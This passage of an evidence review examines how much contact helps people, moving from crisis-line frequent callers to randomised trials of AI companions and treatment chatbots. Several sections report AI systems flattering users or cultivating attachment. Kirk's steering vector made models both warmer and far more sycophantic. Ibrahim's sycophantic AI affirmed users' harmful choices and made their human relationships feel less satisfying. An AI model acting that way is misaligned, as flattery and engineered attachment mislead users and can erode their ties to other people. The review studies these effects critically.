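Pirkis and colleagues used their findings to design a separate service that frequent callers could choose to join. Each caller would have one specially trained helper. The two would agree on goals, how often and how long to talk, and what to do in an emergency. They would exchange names, though the helper could use a false one, and would start each conversation with what had happened since the last. The helper would steer the caller away from going over the same thoughts, and might set homework or work with the caller's doctor on a shared plan.

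The model replaces open access with appointments, but someone in an acute crisis could still ring the ordinary helpline at any time. One option is to taper the appointments from daily to two or three a week, then weekly, fortnightly and monthly, though Pirkis and colleagues offer no new evidence for tapering.

They recognised that the model could backfire, because callers might become attached to their helper or use the new service on top of the old one. They therefore recommended a randomised trial that would measure benefits to callers and count all their calls to both services. The model remains a reasoned proposal. Its main advantage over a simple limit is that the caller agrees to the schedule and gets something better in exchange.

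### Lifeline Australia's 2025 redesign

Lifeline funded the Melbourne research partly because it wanted fewer calls from frequent callers. In a foreword to the 2025 report, chief executive Colin Seery recalls that Lifeline used to discuss whether these callers were a problem to be solved. He now describes answering them, however often they call, as suicide prevention, even if it does not reduce their need to call again.

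The change followed a project that ran from April to November 2024 and covered 874 people who had each called at least 48 times in 90 days. Nine experienced crisis supporters took calls only from this group. They answered 5,413 calls, 3% of all the calls the group made in that time. This implies that the group made about 180,000 calls, or roughly 200 per person, in eight months. Frequent callers are under 1% of Lifeline's users but take up 45.5% of its talk time.

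The special team avoided treating each call as the caller's first, for example by acknowledging that they had rung before. Frequent callers were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes after speaking to this team than to other staff. That suggests the conversations were more satisfying, or at least that fewer people hung up to look for a better counsellor. It does not show whether callers were better off the next day. Brief, solution-focused counselling did not suit most frequent callers.

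The most striking result came from scheduled outgoing calls, in which crisis supporters rang selected people when they were not in crisis, to build coping strategies and write a plan for the next crisis. Participants' average number of calls to Lifeline in a 30-day period fell from 65 before the trial to 30 at follow-up, and their talk time fell from 22 hours to 11. Calls stayed about the same length, at 20 to 22 minutes each, so talk time fell because people rang less often. Eleven hours a month is still a lot of contact, nearly as much as the 12 hours that Ruth and Tom, the two imaginary therapy patients, had in their whole course.

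Lifeline Australia reports neither the number of participants nor a control group for this result. Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean, as with hospital stays in the self-admission studies. On the American line, 45% of one month's frequent callers made fewer than 30 calls the next month, though sometimes because the service had limited their calls. The crisis supporters also chose whom to invite, and may have picked people who seemed ready to change.

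Still, scheduled calls are more attractive than limits because they add support at calm moments without restricting access to the helpline when people are struggling. If people then call the helpline less, the drop is harder to explain by a lack of access. Lifeline's report recommends exploring whether a permanent scheduled-call service is feasible.

### The 2026 guidance

LifeLine International, which supports crisis lines around the world, published the practice guide *Frequent Caller Management* on 20 February 2026. The guide rejects "punitive denial of service" and discretionary limits on access as ineffective, inappropriate and possibly harmful. But it also advises managers to set realistic targets for reducing frequent use, and warns that frequent calling can harm the caller if nobody manages it.

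These positions are compatible if the objection is to limits that staff impose as a punishment or at their own discretion. The guide favours speaking openly with callers about their calling patterns and helping them manage those patterns themselves. It recommends keeping each conversation to a single problem, checking the caller's safety, and encouraging callers to use other services for needs a crisis line can't meet. It also offers the Melbourne model as an option.

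There is little evidence for either half of this advice. On how to respond to frequent callers, LifeLine International cites Mishara and colleagues' review, which found too little evidence to support or rule out any of the ten recommendations, including limits. It cites no study for the statement that unmanaged calling can harm the caller. Both claims may well be true, and it is sensible to be cautious about refusing calls from people who may be suicidal. But so far the claims are experienced people's judgements that research has not confirmed.

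### Two reasons to limit calls

Helplines have two different reasons to limit frequent calls, which discussions often conflate. First, lines are scarce, so a long conversation with one caller may keep another from getting through. Second, calling so often may be bad for the caller.

Scarcity is a strong reason to limit frequent callers. Lifeline answered 735,000 of the 884,000 crisis calls it received in 2014, leaving 149,000 unanswered. If frequent callers made 60% of the calls received, as in the earlier records, halving their calls would have removed about 265,000, far more than went unanswered. A limit could then be fair even if every lost call would have done some good, because someone else might have needed the time more. The strain on volunteers is a similar reason, since they can become frustrated and burn out when they hear the same story many times.

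To justify limits as good for callers, we need evidence that people do better with fewer calls, and there is hardly any. Mishara and Côté told American crisis-line staff in 2024 that no published studies had examined whether frequent calling benefits callers. Most trials of limits counted calls, which is the right measure for a service short of lines but provides little information about callers' health. It is also convenient for an overstretched helpline to believe that its limits help the people it turns away, just as it would be convenient for a company that earns money from long AI conversations to believe the opposite.

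The best reason for a helpline to limit someone to, say, one call a day is that its staff have limited time and can burn out. That reason hardly applies to an AI confidant, because the AI does not burn out and one person's sixth conversation of the night does not usually keep anyone else waiting. Any limit on an AI would have to be justified by the user's own good. The crisis-line research supports that justification with only a plausible mechanism, a few interviews and some drops in call numbers that could have several causes.

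A trial could test whether scheduled calls are better for frequent callers themselves, apart from any benefit of freeing staff for other people. A helpline with enough staff to answer everyone could randomly assign frequent callers to open access or to scheduled calls with an open line for emergencies. Researchers would then track their symptoms, self-harm, social contact and use of other services for a year. If the people with scheduled calls did better, that would be a reason to schedule contact even when nobody else is waiting.

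## Experiments that assigned people to talk with an AI regularly

In most research on crisis lines, people chose how often to call. Experiments with AI can be larger and better controlled, because one AI can talk to thousands of people and researchers can change how it behaves. In most of these experiments, participants talk to an AI for a few minutes a day over several weeks and answer questions about their mood, loneliness and feelings towards the AI.

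### Varying how hard an AI tries to bond

In the largest of these experiments, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the AI encouraged a bond, whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

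Many participants had confided in an AI before. In a survey before the trial, 8% said they used AI weekly for companionship or emotional support, and 4% said they did so daily. Among those who had used AI this way in the past year, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% had used an AI designed for companionship.

A relationship-seeking AI acts to form a social bond, for example by showing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. To control how strongly the AI did this, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a reply. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, to find a further list of numbers that pushes the model towards the first kind. They added this list, the steering vector, at one layer of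 the model:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Each participant talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The model was cold and formal at −1, behaved as usual at 0, and was very warm and social at 1. Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a model out of them. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models hardly changed.

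The experiment involved two kinds of dose, the intensity of the AI's relationship-seeking, set by λ, and repeated exposure. Repeated exposure is closer to dose in therapy research because it concerns the amount of contact. Participants were randomly assigned to a level of intensity, but not to the month-long study or a single chat, and people who sign up for 21 sessions may already like talking to an AI more. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about the effects of the kind of AI people talk to, but much weaker evidence about the effects of how much they talk to it.

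Even the month-long group talked with the AI little compared with a heavy user. Twenty conversations of 5 to 10 minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, whereas the night-time worrier talked for 12 hours over 24 nights.

### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they hardly enjoy any more. Kirk's team measured liking by asking people after each chat how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting by asking them every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

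| Question | Extra points for relationship-seeking AI | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose for both, slightly faster for relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | Fell for both, slightly faster for relationship-seeking AI |
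| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Asked only before and after |

The relationship-seeking models lost most of their early lead in appeal. Their engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder models rose by 0.19, which narrowed the gap by about 7 points between the first chat and the twentieth. A company that chooses between two versions of an AI by asking people after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy the warmer one a month later.

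The growing sadness is harder to interpret because much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access altogether. They were then answering the same question about a farewell instead of a weekend's break, so their answers don't show that attachment grew steadily all month. The faster rise with relationship-seeking models is better evidence, since everyone's access ended at the same point, but the published slope implies an extra rise of only about 3 points from the first week to the last.

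At the end, participants could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, though it took extra time and did not change their pay. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of chats as after a single chat, but this comparison was not randomized.

Attachment, engagement and interest in future AI companionship were all highest at moderate intensity (λ = 0.5) and lower at λ = 1. People may find it off-putting when an AI shows a great deal of emotion or claims a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues also had another AI score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model behaved as if λ were 0.28. The closest setting they tested was λ = 0.5, which produced the most attachment.

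The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's manner did. The researchers measured reliance by whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on what it told them. Discussing personal matters rather than policy raised reliance by 8.6 points, while making the AI relationship-seeking raised it by 2.7. Some of the 8.6-point difference is unsurprising, because a conversation about sleep or an argument with a partner gives people more to act on than a debate about policy. Giving the AI a memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

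### The number needed to harm

The researchers also calculated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They interpret the 23% of participants who came to want the AI more but like it less as showing signs of developing dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts only the direction of each trend and so includes people whose wanting rose and liking fell very slightly. Some people would also fall into this group by chance. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would show both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

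A more useful question is whether the AI's behaviour changed the size of this group. To answer it, the researchers used a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. This is how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking AI rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. This is a difference of 4.3 percentage points, and the published odds ratio implies that the share showing the pattern rose from about 20% to 25%. Personal conversations, compared with policy ones, also led to about one more person showing the pattern for every 23. When people who had personal conversations with a relationship-seeking AI were compared with those who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, there was about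 one more for every 11, and the share rose from about 18% to 27%.

The measure has "harm" in its name, but the experiment did not show that this pattern harmed anyone. Participants could not have extra conversations, so it is unknown whether those who "wanted" the AI more would have used it more. Part of the difference may also come from novelty wearing off. Ratings of the warmer models started high and fell somewhat, while ratings of the colder ones gradually rose, so liking was more likely to fall with a relationship-seeking AI even if wanting had risen equally in both groups. Still, if the pattern does predict dependence, nine extra people in every hundred would mean 90,000 in every million users.

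### Health after a month of conversations

Participants filled in questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but very small average effects, helpful or harmful, at this level of contact.

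People felt slightly better just after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points out of 100. This benefit faded as the sessions went on, and it did not leave people better off a month later.

After a month, participants who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. No individual would notice a difference this small, but its direction is surprising, because one would expect talking about one's problems to help more than talking about policy.

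People who discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-chat group (by 0.09 standard deviations), while people who discussed personal matters were about the same as that group (0.01). Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more beneficial. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing studies to which people were not randomly assigned. The 0.09 is also so close to the bottom of its printed range (0.08 to 0.25) that one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

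The experiment didn't randomly assign anyone to avoid AI for the month, so it can't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. It does show that making an AI warmer doesn't improve people's health over four weeks.

### Heavier use by choice

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, gave people more freedom over how much they talked. They randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions for four weeks. A third of the participants typed to ChatGPT, a third spoke to a version with a neutral voice and a third to one with an engaging voice. Within each group, some had personal conversations, some had non-personal ones and some could talk about anything. Everyone was supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day but could talk for longer. Together they exchanged more than 300,000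 messages, about 11 per person per day.

The nine conditions did not differ significantly in loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in.

Only the first of these findings is causal. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and a third of the people in each condition happen to have a bad month. Those people talk to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day and finish with a loneliness score of 50, while the others talk for 5 minutes a day and finish at 40. The average is then 43.3 in all nine conditions, so comparing the conditions correctly shows no difference. Comparing heavy and light users shows a 10-point gap in every condition, which the chatbot did not cause.

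Adjusting for people's initial loneliness would not solve the problem, because the bad month came later. It is also possible that heavy use made people lonelier, or that heavy use and loneliness each made the other worse. To find out, researchers would have had to assign the number of minutes of use as well as the voice and the topic.

Everyone in the trial talked to ChatGPT, so the lack of differences between conditions doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, note that participants across all conditions became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Without a group that didn't use the chatbot, the trial can't show whether either change would have happened anyway.

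### Relief from loneliness, and how long it lasts

The most positive results come from experiments that measured loneliness immediately after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell during each session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower afterward than in a control group. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

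In related experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. De Freitas attributes this mainly to the feeling of being heard. Each conversation helped about as much as the last, but the relief did not build up across sessions, and people still needed another conversation the next day. If the same holds over longer periods, an AI confidant would mainly provide temporary relief rather than lasting improvement. That relief can be worth having, but it gives people a reason to keep returning.

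A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) measured loneliness in 296 first-semester students. Some texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and a control group wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports. Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing.

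This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that an AI companion helps about as much as a stranger. That finding concerned relief right after a conversation, whereas over two weeks a fellow student can become a friend, or at least an acquaintance. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy. Chatbots don't need care, and UBC suggests that caring for somebody else may be part of what makes people less lonely.

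The comparison may have favoured the human partners. De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The students were also surrounded by possible friends, unlike a housebound person. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), the thesis version of the study, concludes only that a human peer "may be more effective". The trial doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

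Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant effect on loneliness. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games. Nor did the two groups differ significantly in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations.

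The groups did differ on one measure. After one week and again after two, the Replika group scored about half a point higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, on wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now". The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. The paper describes this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions did not specify human company. The scores could equally mean that the chats left people with an unmet need.

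In a survey four weeks after this trial stopped paying participants, 14 of the 65 Replika users who responded said they had kept using the app for at least a while, and 40 of the 65 word-game players said the same of their game. Only six people were still using Replika. Kirk found that relationship-seeking AI made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but this trial suggests that such intentions may not lead to much actual use. It is also evidence that three weeks of daily contact doesn't make most people dependent on a companion app. But people who seek out Replika themselves may be the most likely to become dependent on it.

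The UBC students who had used Sam were also less likely to keep up the routine than those who had texted a person. In both trials, most people showed little sign that they couldn't stop.

### An app that sends people back to other people

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report a better result for Flourish, a wellness app with an AI chatbot called Sunnie. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Students given the app had to use it at least twice a week. They averaged about three and a half days a week, but only about 5 to 20 minutes per week.

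By week six, app users reported more positive feelings than people on the waiting list (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among app users, whose sense of belonging also grew. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

These gains are small, and most of the statistical tests only just reached statistical significance. The students on the waiting list got nothing new, so app users' expecting to benefit could explain part of the difference. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The result may still be right, but an independent trial comparing Flourish with another app would be more convincing.

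If the benefit is real, it may come partly from what Sunnie encourages people to do. After a short conversation, it suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. Cachia's team suspect that these activities added to any relief students got from chatting. The trial can't confirm this, because nobody used the chatbot without the activities. But it shows that an AI can be associated with better social outcomes at a very low dose, the opposite of what one would expect if more conversation were always better.

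### Conversations with an AI that agrees

An AI can also affect how people experience their friends and family without reducing the time they spend with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to have no assigned AI conversations. The sycophantic AI readily affirmed whatever the user thought. Participants assigned an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks.

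Afterwards, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. People in the sycophantic group felt only 0.13 points less understood by the AI than by the people in their lives, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. People may have started to judge their friends by a standard that friends can't meet, because friends get tired and sometimes disagree.

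The effect is small, and the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory outcome. They also chose topics in which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be weaker in everyday conversations. Still, the finding shows why measuring displacement by hours alone is not enough, since a person could see their sister as often as before but enjoy it less.

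Sycophancy also complicates the results on relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. On a standard test, sycophantic answers rose from 37% to 89% as the vector's strength (λ) increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than they used with participants. Some of the attachment they attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore have come from the model agreeing with participants.

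People seem to like sycophantic AI even when they have tried the alternatives. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose an AI's personality would probably not protect them from this effect.

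### Taking AI away for two weeks

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned some people to limited access to an AI confidant and others to unlimited access. The experiments above instead assigned a minimum amount of contact, a fixed schedule or a type of AI.

The closest trial removed access altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices.

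During the two weeks, people without AI became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also had more in-person contact (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10), but their general mood and wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The group that had gone without AI also reported using it less than the others, but the usage records some participants shared did not show a clear difference between the groups.

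This trial can support a causal conclusion about availability, but most participants used AI for practical tasks. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of conversation topics were relationships or personal reflection. Some people reported asking family, friends or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. The loneliness that AI caused may have come from losing many small reasons to talk to people, rather than from confiding in a machine instead of a friend.

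If someone confides in an AI because they have nobody else, losing access might push them to call an old friend, or it might leave them with no one to talk to at one in the morning. The trial excluded people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed many of those who depend on it most.

The participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), but Zhao and colleagues found similar estimates after adjusting for this. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small, but it came from removing something most participants did not consider part of their social lives.

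The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. It was larger for those who had started using ChatGPT earlier, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people. If that explanation is correct, a daily time limit might do little for people who use AI for practical tasks, since they could still get recipes from it in a few minutes instead of calling someone. But people were not randomly assigned an amount of daily use or a time to start using ChatGPT, so other differences between them could have affected both comparisons.

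## Trials of chatbots built as treatment

If extra conversation with an AI helps anyone, it should help people using chatbots designed to treat depression or anxiety. Universities and companies have built several of these on language models like the one behind ChatGPT. In trials since 2025, people given one have usually improved more over a few weeks than people on a waiting list. It is much less clear that people who use them more benefit more.

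### Therabot

The best-known trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues resembling CBT sessions. Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in March 2025. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the researchers recruited 210 US adults through advertisements. All reported clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to an eight-week waiting list.

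Use was partly prompted and partly free. For four weeks the app prompted people every day, though they could also start a conversation whenever they liked. The prompts then stopped, but people kept their access for another four weeks. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives these results:

| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression with Therabot (scale 0–27) | 6.13 points | 7.93 points |
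| Fall in depression on the waiting list | 2.63 points | 4.22 points |
| Advantage for anxiety (effect size) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage for concerns about weight (effect size) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group. Symptoms in the waiting-list group fell by just over half as much, so about half of the Therabot group's improvement would probably have happened anyway. Jacobson also compares the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but the trial didn't assign anyone to see a therapist.

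People who used Therabot spent an average of 6.2 hours on it over 24 days, about half the night-time worrier's total over the same number of days. They often started conversations themselves, and use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Messages per person ranged from 1 to 1,557 and averaged 260. The researchers assigned access but let each person decide how much to use Therabot, so the trial can't show whether the heaviest user would have done just as well with 260 messages.

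The trial is still good evidence that people can benefit from unlimited access to a chatbot of this kind, at least for eight weeks. However, everyone in the Therabot group had access at the last assessment, so it is unknown whether the gains would last without it. Staff also checked Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. People who confide in a general assistant don't usually have a clinical team checking the replies.

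### Longer and larger studies

A trial with longer follow-up assigned 995 university students with psychological distress to 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, was 2.15 points lower in the AI group than on the waiting list at the end of treatment and 2.08 points lower three months later. Depression was 1.99 points lower at the end of treatment and 1.79 points lower three months later. This is the best evidence so far that the benefits of a treatment chatbot can continue after treatment ends.

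At week 12, the AI group also scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than the group therapy patients. It scored lower than the waiting list by almost the same amount, which implies that group therapy had had almost no effect on anxiety by then. The trial therefore doesn't show that the AI would work better than an effective human treatment.

Average results can also be good when many people don't improve. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults who used a mental health model from Slingshot AI. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations on average within ten weeks, yet 57% of participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no control group, so natural recovery may explain much of the average improvement.

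The table shows results from four meta-analyses, with positive numbers favouring the chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that deliver CBT, and *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* covers trials that measured depression. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* is about university students, and *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* is about adolescents and young adults.

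| Trials pooled | Outcome | Comparisons | Effect size | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT chatbots | Depression | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 |
| CBT chatbots | Anxiety | 8 | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.15 |
| Chatbots for depression | Depression | 11 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 1.02 |
| University students | Depression | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| University students | Anxiety | 4 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Adolescents and young adults | Mental distress | 21 | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.46 |

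An effect of about 0.4 on depression seems a fair summary, though results vary widely between trials. The depression analysis estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie between −0.58, a moderate harm, and 1.50. The results for anxiety disagree, perhaps because the student figures come only from comparisons with no treatment or a very light one. The same analysis pooled two comparisons with another conversational program and found no reliable advantage for depression or anxiety. Many of the pooled trials tested older chatbots that followed a script, so the averages may not apply to current systems.

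### A trial that raised use but not benefit

The London company Limbic ran a trial that comes close to testing dose. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to Limbic's chatbot app or a digital workbook. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises. The researchers encouraged participants to use their assigned tool four times a week but did not pay them to use it.

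| Over six weeks | Chatbot app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Fall in depression (scale 0–27) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |
| Fall in anxiety (scale 0–21) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |

People spent nearly four times as long on the app as on the workbook, but their symptoms improved no more. A further analysis found evidence that the two worked equally well: the results were about six times as likely if they did as if they didn't.

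Yet the people who spent longer on their materials improved faster, by roughly 0.15 points a week on each questionnaire, and this link did not differ reliably between the app and the workbook. The comparison between the two groups suggests that this link is not a reason to get people to use the app more, though a company that looked only at its own users would probably conclude that it is. The heaviest users may have been more motivated to get better, and keeping everyone on an app for longer doesn't give them that motivation.

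McFadyen and colleagues take the link as a sign that the CBT materials were helping. That could also be true if people got most of the benefit from a few minutes of reading and the extra chat added little. But the trial had no untreated group to show how much people would have improved anyway. Use also differed by only 45 minutes over six weeks, and probably by somewhat less, because 10% of the workbook group printed their copy. The result is a reason not to treat use as a measure of success, but it doesn't show what several more hours would do.

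### Why heavier users of digital programmes improve more

Older studies of digital programmes, most of them CBT courses without a chatbot, found a similar link. *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 1,808 participants and found a correlation of 0.25 between the number of modules people completed and how much they improved, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in improvement. Of the 35 studies in the full review, 16 found no significant link between use and outcome.

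Time spent seems to matter less than work completed. Six of the studies measured both. In three, people who completed more of the content improved more, but people who spent more time did not. In two, both were linked to improvement, and in one neither was. Too few studies measured time for their results to be pooled, but an earlier review that Gan's team cites also found that improvement was linked to modules completed and not to time spent or logins.

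Part of the reason may be that time is hard to measure. In the trial of 995 students, participants sent one message for every four and a half minutes of recorded use, so they probably spent much of that time on something other than writing. Limbic's researchers discarded app sessions of 93 minutes or more because people had probably left the app open. This cutoff is sensible for a course of short exercises, but it would also remove a real conversation that lasted for hours.

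Most of the courses had between 5 and 12 modules, so the heaviest users in these studies were people who finished the course. Conversation has no such limit. A correlation between finishing a course and feeling better gives no reason to expect that someone who has already had dozens of conversations would benefit from another.

Even with modules, improvement may lead to more use. Depression makes it hard to concentrate or start anything, so someone whose mood lifts in week two may complete more lessons as a result. Self-selection can also hide a benefit, when people stop because they feel better or keep coming back because they feel worse. The correlation of 0.25 is the net result of all these influences, which partly cancel out. *A randomized controlled trial of a therapist-guided online intervention for depressed adults* drew no conclusion about dose because participants had chosen their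 own.

Random assignment can help to separate the effect of using a programme from the kind of person who uses it. If merely being offered the programme does nothing, and the control group can't get it, then:

effect on people who use it = average effect on everyone offered it / share who use it

Suppose people offered a programme improve by 2 points more than the control group, and half of them use it properly. The effect on those users is then 4 points. This calculation is fairer than comparing the users with the whole control group, which includes people who would never have used the programme. Elkes, Cro and colleagues (2024) found in *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions* that few trials examined how use changed the effect, and most of those used methods likely to bias the answer. When they pooled the less biased estimates, the benefit rose only from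 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

*Beyond Usage Time* (Meyer, Betz and colleagues, 2026) explains why hours spent in an app are a poor measure of benefit. A person has to open the app, work properly on an exercise, learn a skill from it and use that skill in daily life. Time in the app measures only the first step, and someone who has learned the skill needs the app less. In one analysis the paper cites, people who used a programme heavily at first and then quickly stopped improved more than groups with higher overall use. Three of the four authors work for a company that makes digital treatments, and they complain that regulators and insurers judge such products by how much people use them. The argument therefore suits their employer, but it is convincing and fits Limbic's result.

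Features meant to keep people using an app don't seem to help much either. *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs* found that mental health apps had an average effect size of 0.43 compared with controls, but apps with more persuasive features weren't used more and didn't produce better results. The trials measured use in 25 ways, which makes any link hard to detect.

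### What treatment chatbots have that companions lack

A treatment chatbot usually starts from a problem the person wants to solve. Limbic's users chose a course on sleep, worry or low mood. The app gave them lessons and exercises they could use when they weren't talking to the AI, such as writing down a gloomy thought and questioning it. The night-time worrier might write down what they fear the flutter means and check in the morning whether it happened. A companion app offers conversation without a target problem, so it's not obvious when the person has had enough.

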